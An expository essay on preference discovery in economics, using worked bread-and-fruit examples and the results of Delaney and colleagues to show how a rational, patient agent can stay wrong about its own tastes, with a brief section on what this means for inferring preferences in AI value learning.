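# How an agent can fail to learn its own preferences, and what this means for value learning

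## True preferences and estimated preferences

Preference discovery is how a person or other agent finds out what it likes by trying things. Economists mostly leave this process out and assume that agents already know their preferences and act on them. That assumption is reasonable for someone buying their usual bread, but less so for someone with little experience of the options.

Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018) give an example from their own lives in *Preference Discovery*. One of them had reached adulthood without eating celeriac because she believed it tasted bad. When she finally tried it, she liked it, and she now eats it regularly. They add that she might have gone without it for life if nothing had induced her to try it, and that she is probably still missing out on other vegetables for the same reason.

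She acted sensibly on what she believed, and she had no reason to buy the vegetable that would have proved her wrong. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) uses a formal model to show that an agent that reasons well, plans ahead and lives a long time can stay wrong about its own tastes until it dies, even though its choices become stable.

### The basic terms

Suppose Alice eats lunch every working day in a canteen that serves tomato soup and celeriac soup. Her *true preferences* are the fixed values that determine how much she actually enjoys a bowl of each, say 5 units for tomato and 9 for celeriac. Her *estimated preferences* are what she currently believes those values to be, and she chooses by them. Her estimate for tomato is correct, but her estimate for celeriac is only 3.4. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo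 and Pin, 2026) represents the true values as a list of numbers, β, which never changes, and the estimates as a second list, β̂, which the consumer revises after each new experience. The two lists can rank the same goods in opposite orders, as Alice's do. Her liking for celeriac is an *undiscovered preference*, a true preference that her experience has not revealed.

The figure of 3.4 comes from Alice's *prior*, the probabilities she assigns to an option's possible values before she tries it. She thinks there is an 80% chance that celeriac soup would be worth 2 to her and a 20% chance that it would be worth 9. Its *expected utility* is the average of these values weighted by their probabilities: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4. The true value is 9, and the 20% chance she gives it may be reasonable given her experience of root vegetables.

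Tomato soup is her *outside option*, a familiar option of known value that is always available. Since 5 is more than 3.4, Alice will order tomato soup every day if she thinks only about that day's lunch.

A more far-sighted Alice also counts later lunches, weighted by her *discount factor*. This is the weight, between 0 and 1, that she gives to a benefit one period later compared with the same benefit now. With a discount factor of 0.9, 10 units of enjoyment tomorrow are worth 9 to her today, and 10 units the day after are worth 8.1. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard goal for such an agent, which is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one period later, and δ the discount factor. A first bowl of celeriac soup lowers Alice's expected enjoyment today by 1.6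 units, but it might increase her enjoyment of lunches for years afterwards. The later gain is more likely to outweigh today's loss if her discount factor is high.

She could skip the experiment if she could work out in advance what she would like. Economists have disagreed about how well people do this. Delaney and colleagues recount that Tibor Scitovsky argued that people predict their own enjoyment badly, while Gary Becker argued the opposite. Most of the evidence they review favours Scitovsky, but people seem fairly good at predicting experiences that are familiar and immediate. This exception includes eating tomato soup, but not celeriac for somebody who has never eaten it.

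### What choices reveal

The textbook account of choice does not allow for a gap between 9 and 3.4. Since Paul Samuelson's work in 1938, economists have inferred preferences from choices. If a person picks x from a menu that also contains y, the choice reveals a preference for x over y. *Revealing preference discovery* (Ferreira and Gravel, 2024) restates this tradition formally. In the classical model, a person has one ranking of all the options, which stays the same over time, and picks the highest-ranked option on every menu. An observer can test the model from choices alone. The best-known requirement, the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that a person who reveals a preference for x over y never reveals the opposite. Stricter versions extend this requirement to chains of choices. Ferreira and Gravel prove that an observer testing the classical model loses nothing by ignoring the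 order in which the choices were made.

Suppose now that Alice can learn from experience. On Monday and Tuesday she picks tomato soup over celeriac. On Wednesday the tomato runs out, so she has to take the celeriac. On Thursday both soups are available again and she picks celeriac. Tuesday's choice contradicts Thursday's, so she fails the classical test, although her true preferences never changed. Ferreira and Gravel address this by marking each option as experienced or unexperienced at the moment of choice. Alice had not tried celeriac on Tuesday, but by Thursday she knew both soups. If the observer treats these as different menus, the contradiction disappears, but the observer then has to know when each choice was made.

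The case where the tomato never runs out is more troubling. Alice orders it every day for thirty years and passes the classical test perfectly. An observer who trusts the test will conclude that she prefers tomato, which is correct for her estimated preferences but not her true ones. Although her consistency is good evidence that she has stopped changing her mind, it is rather poor evidence that she was right to stop.

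Some practical methods rely heavily on the textbook assumption. In contingent valuation, researchers ask people what they would pay for something that has no market price. Bateman, Burgess and colleagues describe official US guidelines from 1993 under which a single yes-or-no question is supposed to be enough. It is enough only if respondents already know what they would pay. Bateman and colleagues test this approach against the alternative that respondents learn their preferences through repetition and experience.

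### Plott's discovered preference hypothesis

The idea that people have to discover their preferences became prominent in economics as a defence of rational choice theory. As experimenters in the 1980s and 1990s found more and more choices that broke the theory's rules, many economists replied that the decisions that matter most for economics are those in which people get the chance to discover and correct their odd preferences. *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* (Sugden, 2024) describes this reply. *The road not taken* (Bruni and Sugden, 2007) likens it to the views of Vilfredo Pareto, who reformulated the theory of choice at the start of the twentieth century. Even Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had already written that people normally correct such anomalies once they notice them, in the 1979 paper that did more than most to discredit the standard theory.

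Charles Plott named this argument the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). In Plott's view, each person has coherent preferences, but their decisions do not necessarily show them. He describes rationality as a "process of discovery" in which people facing an unfamiliar task are prone to various biases, but with enough incentive and experience arrive at considered choices that reflect stable underlying preferences. *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?* (Tufano, 2008) quotes Plott's explanation that this happens through "reflection and practice". Feedback makes this practice useful, because people who see what a choice brought them can choose better next time. The hypothesis implies, as Tufano explains, that when the same people trade repeatedly in a market, their early bids contain mistakes and only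 the later rounds should show what they truly want.

Plott did not settle how much experience is enough, or what it has to be experience of. Practice gives a person feedback only on the options they pick, and they pick by their estimated preferences. Alice has thirty years of practice at choosing lunch, with prompt feedback and a real stake in the outcome, but none of that feedback has been about celeriac.

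Kahneman raised a related complaint in a comment published alongside Plott's chapter, which Sugden summarises. Kahneman read Plott as treating rational choice as needing no explanation and using psychology only to account for errors. This is like studying vision by explaining optical illusions but not accurate sight, which needs explaining too. The complaint also applies to tastes. If people do learn what they like, they must do so by some process, and we can ask when that process fails. Other critics doubt that people have settled preferences to discover, and hold that people construct them as they choose. Models of preference discovery assume that fixed true preferences exist.

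### Facts, tastes and changes of taste

Alice could misjudge the celeriac soup because she wrongly thinks it is full of cream. She could also know exactly what is in it and still misjudge how much she would enjoy it. The economists Braga and Starmer (2005) call learning about objective circumstances "institutional learning" and learning about one's own tastes "value learning". Delaney and colleagues adopt these terms but study only the learning of tastes, so they assume that the agent already knows every objective feature of every good. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) draws a similar distinction between uncertainty about states of the world and uncertainty about one's own values.

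Uncertainty about one's own tastes can be hard to distinguish mathematically from uncertainty about the world. Della Lena and colleagues remark that their β can stand either for a consumer's fixed tastes or for the objective quality of the goods. Cyert and DeGroot, whom London and Mohseni cite as forerunners from the 1970s, likewise treated an agent's own values as an unknown quantity to estimate from data. In practice, the two kinds of uncertainty differ in where the evidence comes from. Alice can check for cream by reading a label or asking the cook, but no label lists how much she will enjoy the food, and another diner's opinion helps her only to the extent that their tastes are alike. Ferreira and Gravel take a more serious example from earlier work, in which patients have to learn about antidepressants by taking them.

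People learn some things about their values by thinking alone. London and Mohseni imagine an arborist and a baker who quarrel over a rare orange until each works out what they want it for. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so both can have what they value most. This is the "reflection" half of Plott's phrase. Reflection can settle a good deal, but Alice cannot use it to learn how celeriac tastes.

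An undiscovered preference is also different from a changed one. Suppose Alice refused olives at ten and loves them at forty. Her palate may have changed, in which case she was right about herself at ten. Or she may have disliked the look of olives but would have enjoyed them all along. The two stories differ in how much she would have enjoyed an olive at ten, so an observer who knows only that she used to refuse olives and now eats them cannot tell which is true. Models of preference discovery assume that true preferences stay fixed, so an agent that reverses a choice between the same options must have learned something. London and Mohseni similarly distinguish their topic from "transformative" experiences, which alter what a person prefers.

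An undiscovered preference also differs from indecision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people who cannot rank two options do have a complete ranking, which they could discover by observation or introspection. These people know they lack an answer, whereas Alice would say without hesitation that she prefers tomato.

### Why this matters for value learning

In AI research, *value learning* means a system's inference of what a person or other agent values, usually from behaviour or stated judgements, which differs from Braga and Starmer's use of the term. One standard method is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes a series of actions and infers the reward function, the scoring of outcomes, that those actions would best serve. Rawat and Rust show that economists who estimate preferences from choices over time face the same problem and have arrived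 at similar mathematics. The largest real-world application they know of inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Researchers in both fields usually assume that people act on their preferences more or less rationally, perhaps with random slips. Inferring rewards from actions requires some rule that connects the two, and the simplest is that people mostly do what they like best. Even with that rule, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. The rule fails for someone who is still learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that recommends films to a user who tries a range of genres before deciding that they enjoy thrillers most. Some of the user's early choices are experiments, and a system that treats them as settled preferences will misjudge what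 the user likes. Alice's preferences may be even harder to infer, because she has stopped experimenting and her orders look just like those of a person who knows what she likes.

### Three ways that learning can stop

Alice may have ended up there because she never tried celeriac. She expected to like it less than tomato, and the chance of a pleasant surprise did not seem worth the risk of a disappointing lunch. This is the only obstacle to learning in the model of Delaney and colleagues, where the agent learns exactly how much she gets from a good after one adequate portion. If so, a single free bowl would correct her estimate.

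She may instead have had an unlucky trial. If the cook burnt the one batch she tasted, she would lower her estimate and stop ordering the soup, so she would never taste the better bowls that could have corrected it. This can happen only when the same option turns out better on some days than on others. *Discovered Preferences for Risky and Non-Risky Goods* (Jacobson, Delaney and Moenig, 2014), which presents an earlier version of the theory, found that people have difficulty learning their preferences for options with random outcomes. One free bowl might not be enough here, since it could be another bad one.

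Or Alice may eat celeriac every week and still not know how much she likes it, because she has only ever had it mashed half and half with potato. She learns from each serving how much she likes the mash, but not how much of the pleasure comes from each vegetable. Della Lena and colleagues model this difficulty and conclude that more experience does not always improve learning, because what a consumer can learn depends on which goods she has had together and which apart. More servings of the same mash would not help Alice separate the two, but a plate of plain celeriac would.

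## Why a rational agent leaves some things untried

The simplest way for an agent to stay wrong about something is never to try it. The agent then has too little experience to correct its mistake, even if none of that experience is misleading. Delaney and colleagues isolated this problem in a model that makes learning as easy as possible but adds a cost for trying new things. They proved that a rational agent might never discover all its preferences, even if it lives forever. The proofs are in the appendices of their 2018 paper, and most are short enough to follow in words.

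### The model

Their agent, Alice, lives through a finite or infinite series of periods, with the same income and the same prices in each. One good, say bread, is always on sale, and she knows exactly how much she likes it. This good is her outside option. Every other good has its own fixed probability of being on sale in a given period, regardless of what else is available, so Alice may find bread and apples today and bread, mangoes and rhubarb tomorrow. The list of goods is finite, but it can include services and experiences as well as food, and some of the "goods" may be things she would rather avoid.

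Her true preferences never change. What she gets from a meal is the sum of what she gets from each thing in it:

u = u₁(x₁; b₁) + u₂(x₂; b₂) + …

Here x₁ is the amount she eats of the first good, and b₁ is a number that fixes how much she enjoys it. Alice knows everything about this formula except the values of b. For each good she has not tried, she has a prior over the possible values of b. The prior can be badly wrong, but it must give some probability to values close to the true one. If she would in fact enjoy a kumquat, she may think this very unlikely, but she never rules it out.

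To find out, she has to eat at least a minimum amount, which Delaney and colleagues call a "nibble". If she does, she perceives exactly how much she enjoyed the good, even if she ate other things at the same meal. Only one number was unknown, so she now knows her taste for that good completely. If she eats less than a nibble, she learns nothing. She never forgets what she has learned, and she learns nothing about one good by eating another.

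Under these rules, Alice keeps her prior belief about a good until she tries it, and then she knows the truth about it. A list of the goods she has tried is therefore enough to describe everything she has learned.

### What the assumptions do

Delaney and colleagues deliberately chose assumptions that make learning one's tastes easier than it is for anyone in reality. If Alice enjoyed mango only with rice, she would have to learn about combinations as well as individual goods. If it took several numbers to describe her taste for mangoes, one mouthful might not reveal them all. If she noticed only how much she liked the whole meal, she could not tell which part she liked. If she forgot what she had learned, she would have to learn it again. If mangoes varied from batch to batch, they could mislead her, which is a separate way for learning to fail. Each of these complications should leave her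 knowing less, so a failure that occurs without them is likely to be worse with them.

Random availability also helps Alice, though less obviously. If every fruit were always on sale, she might never try one that she expected to be quite nice, because another always looked nicer. When availability varies, each fruit is eventually the only alternative to bread.

Not all of the assumptions help Alice. One is that trying a good teaches her nothing about any other, though people learn about one good from another all the time. Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, models a commuter who has never used Uber but expects to feel much the same about all ride services, so a trip with Lyft tells her something about Uber. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say which way dropping this assumption would change their result, because each trial would teach Alice more,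 but she would also have to learn how her tastes are connected.

Because Alice cannot save, she will never know whether she likes a good if the minimum trial costs more than one period's income. The paper's example is the Densuke watermelon. But the ban on saving also keeps the problem simple, because knowledge is the only thing she can carry from one period into the next.

The two remaining assumptions, the bread and the minimum trial, together ensure that Alice always gives up something she knows she likes to find out about something else.

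### When a trial is worth its cost

A myopic agent would buy whatever bundle looked best today and would learn about new goods only when they happened to be in it. When Alice chooses today's bundle x, she also counts later periods, weighted by her discount factor δ. Economists write her problem as a value function, a rule that gives the best total she can expect from any starting point:

V(beliefs, basket) = max over x of { E[u(x)] + δ · E[V(next beliefs, next basket)] }

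The function V appears on both sides because tomorrow's problem has the same form as today's. The only differences are that the shop will have a different basket of goods, which Alice cannot control, and that she may have learned another of her tastes, depending on what she eats today. The chance to learn a taste gives her a reason to eat something that does not look like the best choice.

In Cooke's example, a commuter knows how much she likes the bus and thinks Uber is probably worse, though she isn't sure. She expects to start a new job within walking distance the next day, so she takes the bus to work that morning. During the day she learns that she will stay in her old job for a few more weeks, and she takes an Uber home. She knew no more about Uber in the evening than in the morning, but she now had several weeks of trips on which she could use what she learned. An observer who inferred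 her preferences directly from her choices would wrongly conclude that she had contradicted herself. Cooke defines experimentation by this pattern of choosing the bus when the choice won't come up again and Uber when it will.

Delaney and colleagues state the condition for such experimental consumption exactly. Suppose that an untried good i is on sale and that a myopic Alice would not buy a minimum trial of it. Let U be the most enjoyment she can expect from today's basket. Let Uᵢ be the most she can expect if she first buys a minimum trial of good i and then spends the rest of her money as well as possible. She tries the good if she can afford it and

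U − Uᵢ < δ × φᵢ

The left side is the enjoyment Alice gives up today. On the right, φᵢ is the expected gain from knowing her taste for the good, measured from the next period onwards. It equals a₁ + δa₂ + δ²a₃ + …, where a₁ is the improvement she can expect in her choice one period after the trial, a₂ the improvement two periods after it, and so on. None of these terms can be negative, because she need never eat the good again if she dislikes it, so a trial can be worth making even when she expects to be disappointed. Alice never eats more than the minimum when she experiments, because with a larger portion she would give up more enjoyment and learn nothing extra.

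### Bread and an unknown fruit

A small example shows how the condition works. Bread is worth 65 units of enjoyment to Alice. An unfamiliar fruit is worth either 50 or 70, and she thinks the two are equally likely. She eats one unit of one food in each period, and she can't try less than a whole unit. The fruit is available in a quarter of all periods, and Alice lives forever. These numbers fall within the ranges that Delaney and colleagues used in an online experiment, where bread was worth 65 points and imaginary fruits between 50 and 80.

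The fruit is worth 60 on average, so a trial costs her 65 − 60 = 5 in expected enjoyment. If it turns out to be worth 50, she goes back to bread and nothing later changes. If it turns out to be worth 70, she gains 5 over bread every time she sees it from then on. The chance of this is one half, so the expected gain is 2.5 for each later appearance. The fruit appears once in four periods, which makes 0.625 per period. Adding up all the later periods, each discounted once more than the one before, gives

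gain from a trial = 0.625 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 0.625 × δ/(1 − δ)

If Alice's discount factor is 0.9, then δ/(1 − δ) is 9 and the gain is 5.6. This is more than 5, so she tries the fruit the first time she sees it. Waiting would only delay the same net gain.

Ben has the same tastes and beliefs as Alice, but his discount factor is 0.85. For him δ/(1 − δ) is about 5.7, and the gain from trying the fruit is 3.5. This is less than the cost of a trial, which is 5, so he buys bread. Buying bread teaches him nothing about the fruit, so he faces the same cost and gain the next time the fruit appears, and he buys bread every time. With these tastes and beliefs, the discount factor above which an agent tries the fruit is 8/9, or about 0.89.

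If the fruit is really worth 70, Ben loses 5 units of enjoyment each time he passes it up, forever. His decision was right given what he believed and how much he cared about the future. He also sees no sign that anything is wrong, because he expects 65 from his bread and gets 65.

The example also shows why the passage of time alone will not lead him to try the fruit. In an endless life, the gain from a trial is the same in every period. In a finite life, the gain shrinks as the end approaches, because fewer occasions remain to use the knowledge. Even Alice would need at least 21 periods after the trial to make it worthwhile. An agent who first turns down a fruit may still try it later because of something it learns about other goods.

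### Why the first taste must have a minimum size

Ben would try the fruit if he could buy a small enough piece. Suppose he could learn as much from half a unit as from a whole one, and could fill up on bread. He would then give up 2.5 instead of 5 to try the fruit. The gain would still be 3.5, because it depends on what he would do with the knowledge and not on how much fruit he ate to get it, so the trial would be worthwhile. The same is true of any minimum trial below about 70% of a unit.

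If the minimum trial shrank towards nothing, so would what an agent gives up by trying a fruit. Ben would then sample a fruit with even one chance in a million of being better than bread, because he would still have something to gain. The prior always leaves some probability on values near the truth, so an agent that could take vanishingly small samples would discover every good that it truly prefers to bread. The central result of Delaney and colleagues would then no longer hold. They defend the minimum as realistic, because an atom of apple on the tongue does not teach anyone whether they like apples. The constant supply of bread also matters, because if some periods offered Alice nothing else that she wanted, she could try a new fruit in one of them and give up nothing.

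The minimum trial is essential here because even the smallest effective trial teaches Alice everything. Where small experiments teach only a little, learning can fail even without a minimum. Delaney and colleagues say that the agents in two earlier models always learn fully because they can take small samples at little loss. One of those models comes from *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988). But Easley and Kiefer report that their agent's beliefs converge in the long run, though not always to the truth, and that in a class of examples it is optimal to stop short of complete learning.

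Loertscher and McLennan (2020), in *Some People Never Learn, Rationally*, explain one way this can happen. Their agent can choose from a continuous range of actions, one of which is completely uninformative because its results look the same whatever the truth is. When the agent's beliefs come close to the point at which this action seems best, the agent chooses a similar action. It loses almost nothing by doing so, but it also learns almost nothing, so its beliefs barely move. They may move nearer to the point, which slows learning further, or away from it, which speeds learning up. Over time, they tend to move nearer. For example, if one step halves the distance and the next increases it by half, the beliefs end up at three quarters of the original distance. Loertscher and McLennan prove that beliefs can converge on such a point, leaving the truth unknown, both when the agent does not care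 about the future and when it cares a little.

Delaney and colleagues also point out that when an agent must choose between separate options, even one experiment may require a sacrifice that cannot be reduced below some positive amount. A person deciding whether to take a job or marry someone is in roughly this position. They suggest that such choices correspond to goods with a large minimum trial in their model.

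### How far patience solves the problem

In the fruit example, the gain from a trial is 0.625 × δ/(1 − δ), which grows without limit as the discount factor δ approaches 1. A sufficiently patient agent will therefore try the fruit however large the immediate loss from the trial. The table shows how fast the gain grows and the minimum probability the agent must assign to the fruit being worth 70 rather than 50 for the trial to be worthwhile.

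| Discount factor | Gain from a trial if the chances are even | Lowest chance of a good fruit that justifies a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 3.5 | 55% |
| 0.90 | 5.6 | 48% |
| 0.95 | 11.9 | 34% |
| 0.99 | 61.9 | 10% |
| 0.999 | 624 | 1.2% |

To calculate the last column, we write p for the chance that the fruit is worth 70. Trying the fruit then lowers the expected immediate payoff by 15 − 20p and raises the expected discounted value of later choices by 1.25p × δ/(1 − δ). These are equal when p = 15 / (20 + 1.25 × δ/(1 − δ)). For any discount factor below 1, an agent with a low enough p will never try the fruit, but if p is above 0, a high enough discount factor makes the fruit worth trying.

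Brezzi and Lai (2000) had also proved that learning can remain incomplete when an agent chooses repeatedly among uncertain options. Delaney and colleagues say in a footnote that this happens "for a different reason (discounting)" from the one they study, which is that trying one option means giving up another. The two reasons are harder to separate than the footnote suggests. Ben would have to give up 5 to try the fruit, and this stops him only because he expects to gain less than 5. In an endless life, that gain is finite only because he discounts it. Without discounting, he would compare one disappointing lunch with an unending series of better ones, and he would try the fruit. Delaney and colleagues do say elsewhere in the 2018 paper that learning is incomplete because its benefits are finite. Their result requires that what the agent gives up cannot shrink to zero and that what it gains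 cannot grow without limit, and either discounting or a short life can limit the gain.

The length of a period matters a lot. A discount factor of 0.9 is unremarkable if Ben can choose the fruit only once in several years, but it is extreme as a daily figure, because a pleasure one month away would count for about 4% of the same pleasure now. Suppose instead that Ben chooses lunch daily and gives a benefit one year later 95% of the weight of a benefit now. He should then try the fruit if he thinks there is at least a 1 in 600 chance that it is worth 70.

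The same arithmetic raises a difficulty for the canteen example, in which Alice orders tomato soup for thirty years. She expects to enjoy a bowl of celeriac soup 1.6 units less than a bowl of tomato. She also thinks there is a 20% chance that celeriac would give her 4 units more than tomato on every later day, an average gain of 0.8 per day. A daily discount factor of only two thirds would be enough to make her try it. She would therefore order tomato for thirty years only if she were myopic or nearly so.

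Deliberate, far-sighted refusal is therefore a poor explanation of why somebody avoids a cheap vegetable that is always in the shops, unless they are almost certain they would hate it. It better explains why people avoid goods that are rarely available or that require a large first trial. For everyday foods, failure to look ahead seems more plausible. It is also more damaging, because a myopic agent refuses any good that looks even slightly worse than bread, however large the possible upside.

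### Which goods the agent learns and which it never learns

The fruit example has only one unknown good. When there are many, what Alice learns about one can change whether another is worth trying. Proposition 2 of Delaney and colleagues covers this case. According to one half of it, if Alice lives forever, she will eventually learn her taste for every affordable good that already looks better than bread.

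The proof relies on the baskets being random. Even if Alice expects to like a mango more than bread, she will not eat it on a day when peaches look better still. But on some days the shop has only bread and mangoes, and such a day has the same nonzero chance in every period. On the first of these days, Alice eats a mango because she expects to enjoy it, and she learns her taste for mangoes as a by-product. If there are nine fruits and each is on sale in a quarter of periods, a given fruit is the only one on sale about once in 40 periods. The chance that this never happens in 200 periods is about 0.6%, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of periods grows. Alice might learn about mangoes sooner, from a basket that also contains other fruit, but the proof does not depend on this.

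The other half is that Alice will never learn her taste for a good if it looks worse than bread and if, whatever she may discover about the other goods, the loss from trying it exceeds the discounted gain. To prove that she never will, Delaney and colleagues have to rule out every way she might change her mind.

Alice gives up the least by trying the good when the basket contains only that good and bread, because any other attractive item would add to what she forgoes. If she refuses it then, she will also refuse it in any larger basket, as long as her other beliefs stay the same. Only eating the good would change her belief about it. Waiting does not make a trial more attractive, since the gain from one stays constant in an endless life and shrinks in a finite one. Her choice could therefore change only if she learned something about another good. Each of the other goods is either still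 at its prior or fully known, so there are only finitely many combinations of these discoveries. The second condition covers all of them, so she never tries the good.

Some goods fall between these two groups. They look worse than bread but might be worth trying, depending on what Alice already knows. Delaney and colleagues use rhubarb and kumquats as an example, to which we can apply the numbers above. Suppose that rhubarb is equally likely to be worth 50 or 70, and that Alice, with her discount factor of 0.9, thinks kumquats are barely better than bread. If she now finds rhubarb with only bread as the alternative, the gain from a trial is close to 5.6, more than the 5 she expects to lose by trying it, so she tries it. Now suppose that she finds kumquats first and learns that they are worth 80 to her. Rhubarb can then improve her lunch only on days without kumquats. If kumquats are on sale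 half the time, the gain from trying rhubarb falls to 2.8, well below the expected loss, and she never tries it.

So two people with identical tastes, beliefs and patience can end up knowing different things about themselves because of what the shop happened to have first. In this example, the luckier person knows less but is not much worse off, since she has her kumquats. Still, if rhubarb is worth 70 to her, she loses 5 on every day when rhubarb is the best thing available.

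Delaney and colleagues distinguish such losses from harmless ignorance, such as Alice not knowing whether rotten mango is less disgusting than rotten guava. They say she has reached "full relevant discovery" when she has discovered all the goods that are truly better than bread. Proposition 2 implies that she might not reach it, because the model allows a good to be excellent but look terrible.

### How choices settle down

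Delaney and colleagues prove that Alice's estimated preferences eventually stop changing, because there are only so many goods to discover. Suppose she still has a discovery ahead of her. Then, on her present beliefs, there must be some basket in which she would try a new good, and she would also try that good if it were alone with the bread. Each period has at least some fixed chance of offering her that pairing, so she will not wait for ever. Each discovery uses up one unknown good, and she never forgets it, so she cannot make more discoveries than there are unknown goods. With nine fruits that are each on sale a quarter of the time, her last discovery comes within about 360 periods on average, and probably much sooner.

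The proof shows that Alice stops learning after a finite time, but not that she learns everything by then. Her choices therefore need not settle at her true preferences, as Delaney and colleagues put it in the 2025 paper. In the 2018 version, they add that stable choices in studies that follow the same people over time are not evidence against preference discovery.

*Learning, experimentation and the convergence of the discovered preferences* (Kapera, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model, in which a consumer is uncertain about their own tastes and can experiment to learn more about them. Under an assumption about how the consumer's probabilities respond to learning, Kapera proves that estimated preferences never fully converge on the true ones. Either the consumer stops experimenting, or the experiments stay close to the best option found so far. In the second case, a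 consumer might keep adjusting the seasoning of their tomato soup for years without trying the celeriac soup. Their choices would never become completely fixed, but they would learn nothing about whether they like celeriac soup better.

If Alice tries the fruit and finds that it is worth 50, she will have chosen fruit over bread one day and bread over fruit the next, from the same basket. Delaney and colleagues call this a choice reversal, to make clear that her true preferences have not changed. They prove that, whatever her true tastes are, there are priors under which a reversal has some chance of occurring at any given time. In their construction, a fruit goes on sale for the first time, with only bread as the alternative, and the same two goods are offered the next day. They set the prior so that Alice is just willing to eat a minimum trial amount on the first day. By the second day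 she knows her taste for the fruit, so she eats a different amount. The probability of a reversal falls to zero as her estimates settle.

Ben never tries the fruit and never reverses a choice. If Alice tries the fruit and dislikes it, her choices contradict each other once, but she knows her own tastes.

### What the agent loses

Delaney and colleagues measure Alice's loss by comparing what she gets in each period with what she would have got if she had known her true preferences. She gets less either because she is mistaken about what she likes and chooses badly, or because she knowingly accepts a worse lunch in order to learn.

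Alice and Ben each incur one of the two kinds of loss. When Alice tries the fruit, there is an even chance that it is worth only 50, which is 15 less than bread. Her expected loss is therefore 7.5 at the first appearance and zero after that. Ben has an even chance of passing up a fruit that is worth 5 more than bread, so his expected loss is 2.5 at every appearance. Their total expected losses are equal after the third appearance, and Ben's is larger from the fourth onwards. His decision is still right by his own standards, because he gives those later losses so little weight.

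Proposition 6 is the general result. If at least one affordable good is truly better than bread, there is a prior under which Alice's expected loss is above zero in every period. The loss never rises over time, but it need not approach zero, however long she lives. To prove this, Delaney and colleagues choose a prior pessimistic enough to meet the conditions under which Alice never tries a good. That good and bread will keep coming up together, and each time she will make the wrong choice. Their argument that the loss does not rise is less formal. Discoveries bring her estimates closer to the truth, and she has fewer and fewer reasons to experiment.

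Delaney and colleagues regard the persistent loss as their most important result, and it does challenge the idea that enough experience will eliminate such losses. However, the result shows only that a persistent loss can happen. The prior in the proof can be chosen to produce the loss, and the proof does not establish how often people have priors like that. A person whose first impressions were usually accurate would lose little. Delaney and colleagues reply that sensible guesses, based on similar goods or other people's reports, reduce the problem but do not remove it unless the guesses are perfect.

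### Why the surviving mistakes are mostly pessimistic

Alice is likely to eat a fruit she overrates and discover her mistake, but she is likely to leave alone a fruit she underrates and go on underrating it. Delaney and colleagues conclude that her remaining mistakes should be increasingly pessimistic as she gets older. They argue for this informally, without proof.

The argument applies to goods close to the borderline. Alice tries every good that looks delicious, so she corrects both kinds of error about those. She corrects neither kind among goods that are awful and look awful, because she never tries them. But if a fruit is about as good as bread, she tries it if she slightly overestimates it and skips it if she slightly underestimates it.

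To estimate the size of the effect, suppose the true values of many fruits are spread evenly between 50 and 80, and Alice's first guess about each is wrong by up to 25 in either direction, with all errors equally likely. For simplicity, suppose also that she is myopic and that every fruit is at some point the only alternative to the bread. Her errors average zero at the start. She tries every fruit she guesses to be worth more than 65, which is half of them, and this corrects her errors about those fruits. About 85% of the remaining errors are underestimates, and on average she thinks the untried fruits are worth 11 units less than they are.

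This outcome depends on how Alice forms her guesses. Some are as low as 25, although no fruit is worth less than 50, and an agent who knew the true range would have raised them. Suppose instead that her priors are accurate on average, so that of all the fruits she gives an even chance of being worth 70, half really are. Because she uses those priors to decide what to try, the fruits she leaves untried are, on average, exactly as good as she expects. Ben's fruit, which he values at 60, is an example. If a thousand people like Ben each faced a different fruit and had priors that were accurate in this way, about half would underestimate their fruit by 10 and about half would overestimate it by 10. Many of these errors would persist, but they would average out, so the group would not be pessimistic overall. A general proof that pessimism grows would therefore need some assumption about how priors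 relate to true values, and the model includes almost none.

Even then, only the people who underestimate the fruit lose anything by their mistake, and they lose 5 every time it is on sale. Those who overestimate it lose nothing, because they still expect it to be worse than bread and do not eat it.

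## Which conditions make undiscovered preferences likely

An agent leaves a good untried when it would lose more by trying it than it is likely to gain later from the knowledge. A condition makes undiscovered preferences more common only if it increases that loss or reduces that gain, and several do both. Proposition 3 of Delaney and colleagues lists eleven conditions under which Alice is less likely to learn a taste, other things being equal.

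In the bread-and-fruit example, with a discount factor of 0.9, Alice gives up 5 units of expected enjoyment to run a trial and gains 5.6 later. These amounts are so close that a small change is enough to stop her from running it. Each row of the table changes only one thing.

| What changes | Cost of a trial | Later gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Her discount factor is 0.85 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
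| She has only 20 periods left after the trial | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| The fruit is on sale in 20% of periods, not 25% | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| She gives it a 45% chance of being good, not 50% | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Bread is worth 66, not 65 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| The fruit costs extra money worth 1 unit of enjoyment | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| She is risk averse: each unit below bread counts 10% extra | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| She thinks the fruit is worth 55 or 65, not 50 or 70 | 5.0 | 0 |

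Alice tries the fruit only in the first row. Someone further from the edge would need larger changes, but in the same directions.

### What raises the cost

A low opinion of the fruit gives Alice two reasons not to try it. She expects a worse lunch today, and she thinks it less likely that she will ever use what she learns. Better bread discourages her in the same two ways, and so do competing foods such as the kumquats in the earlier example. But better bread also makes the mistake smaller. If bread is worth 66, Alice loses 4 instead of 5 each time she misses a fruit worth 70.

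Income matters because it determines how much of a good an agent can buy after learning that it likes it. Ben, whose discount factor is 0.85, refused the fruit when he could afford one unit of food per period, since he would have given up 5 to gain 3.5. If he can afford two units, he still gives up 5 to try one unit of fruit, but a good fruit would improve both units each time it appears later. The gain doubles to 7.1, so he tries it. If the fruit costs just 5% more than bread, he refuses it again. Each unit of fruit then displaces more bread, so he would give up 8.3 to try it, and the gain falls to 2.4 because even a good fruit is barely worth its price.

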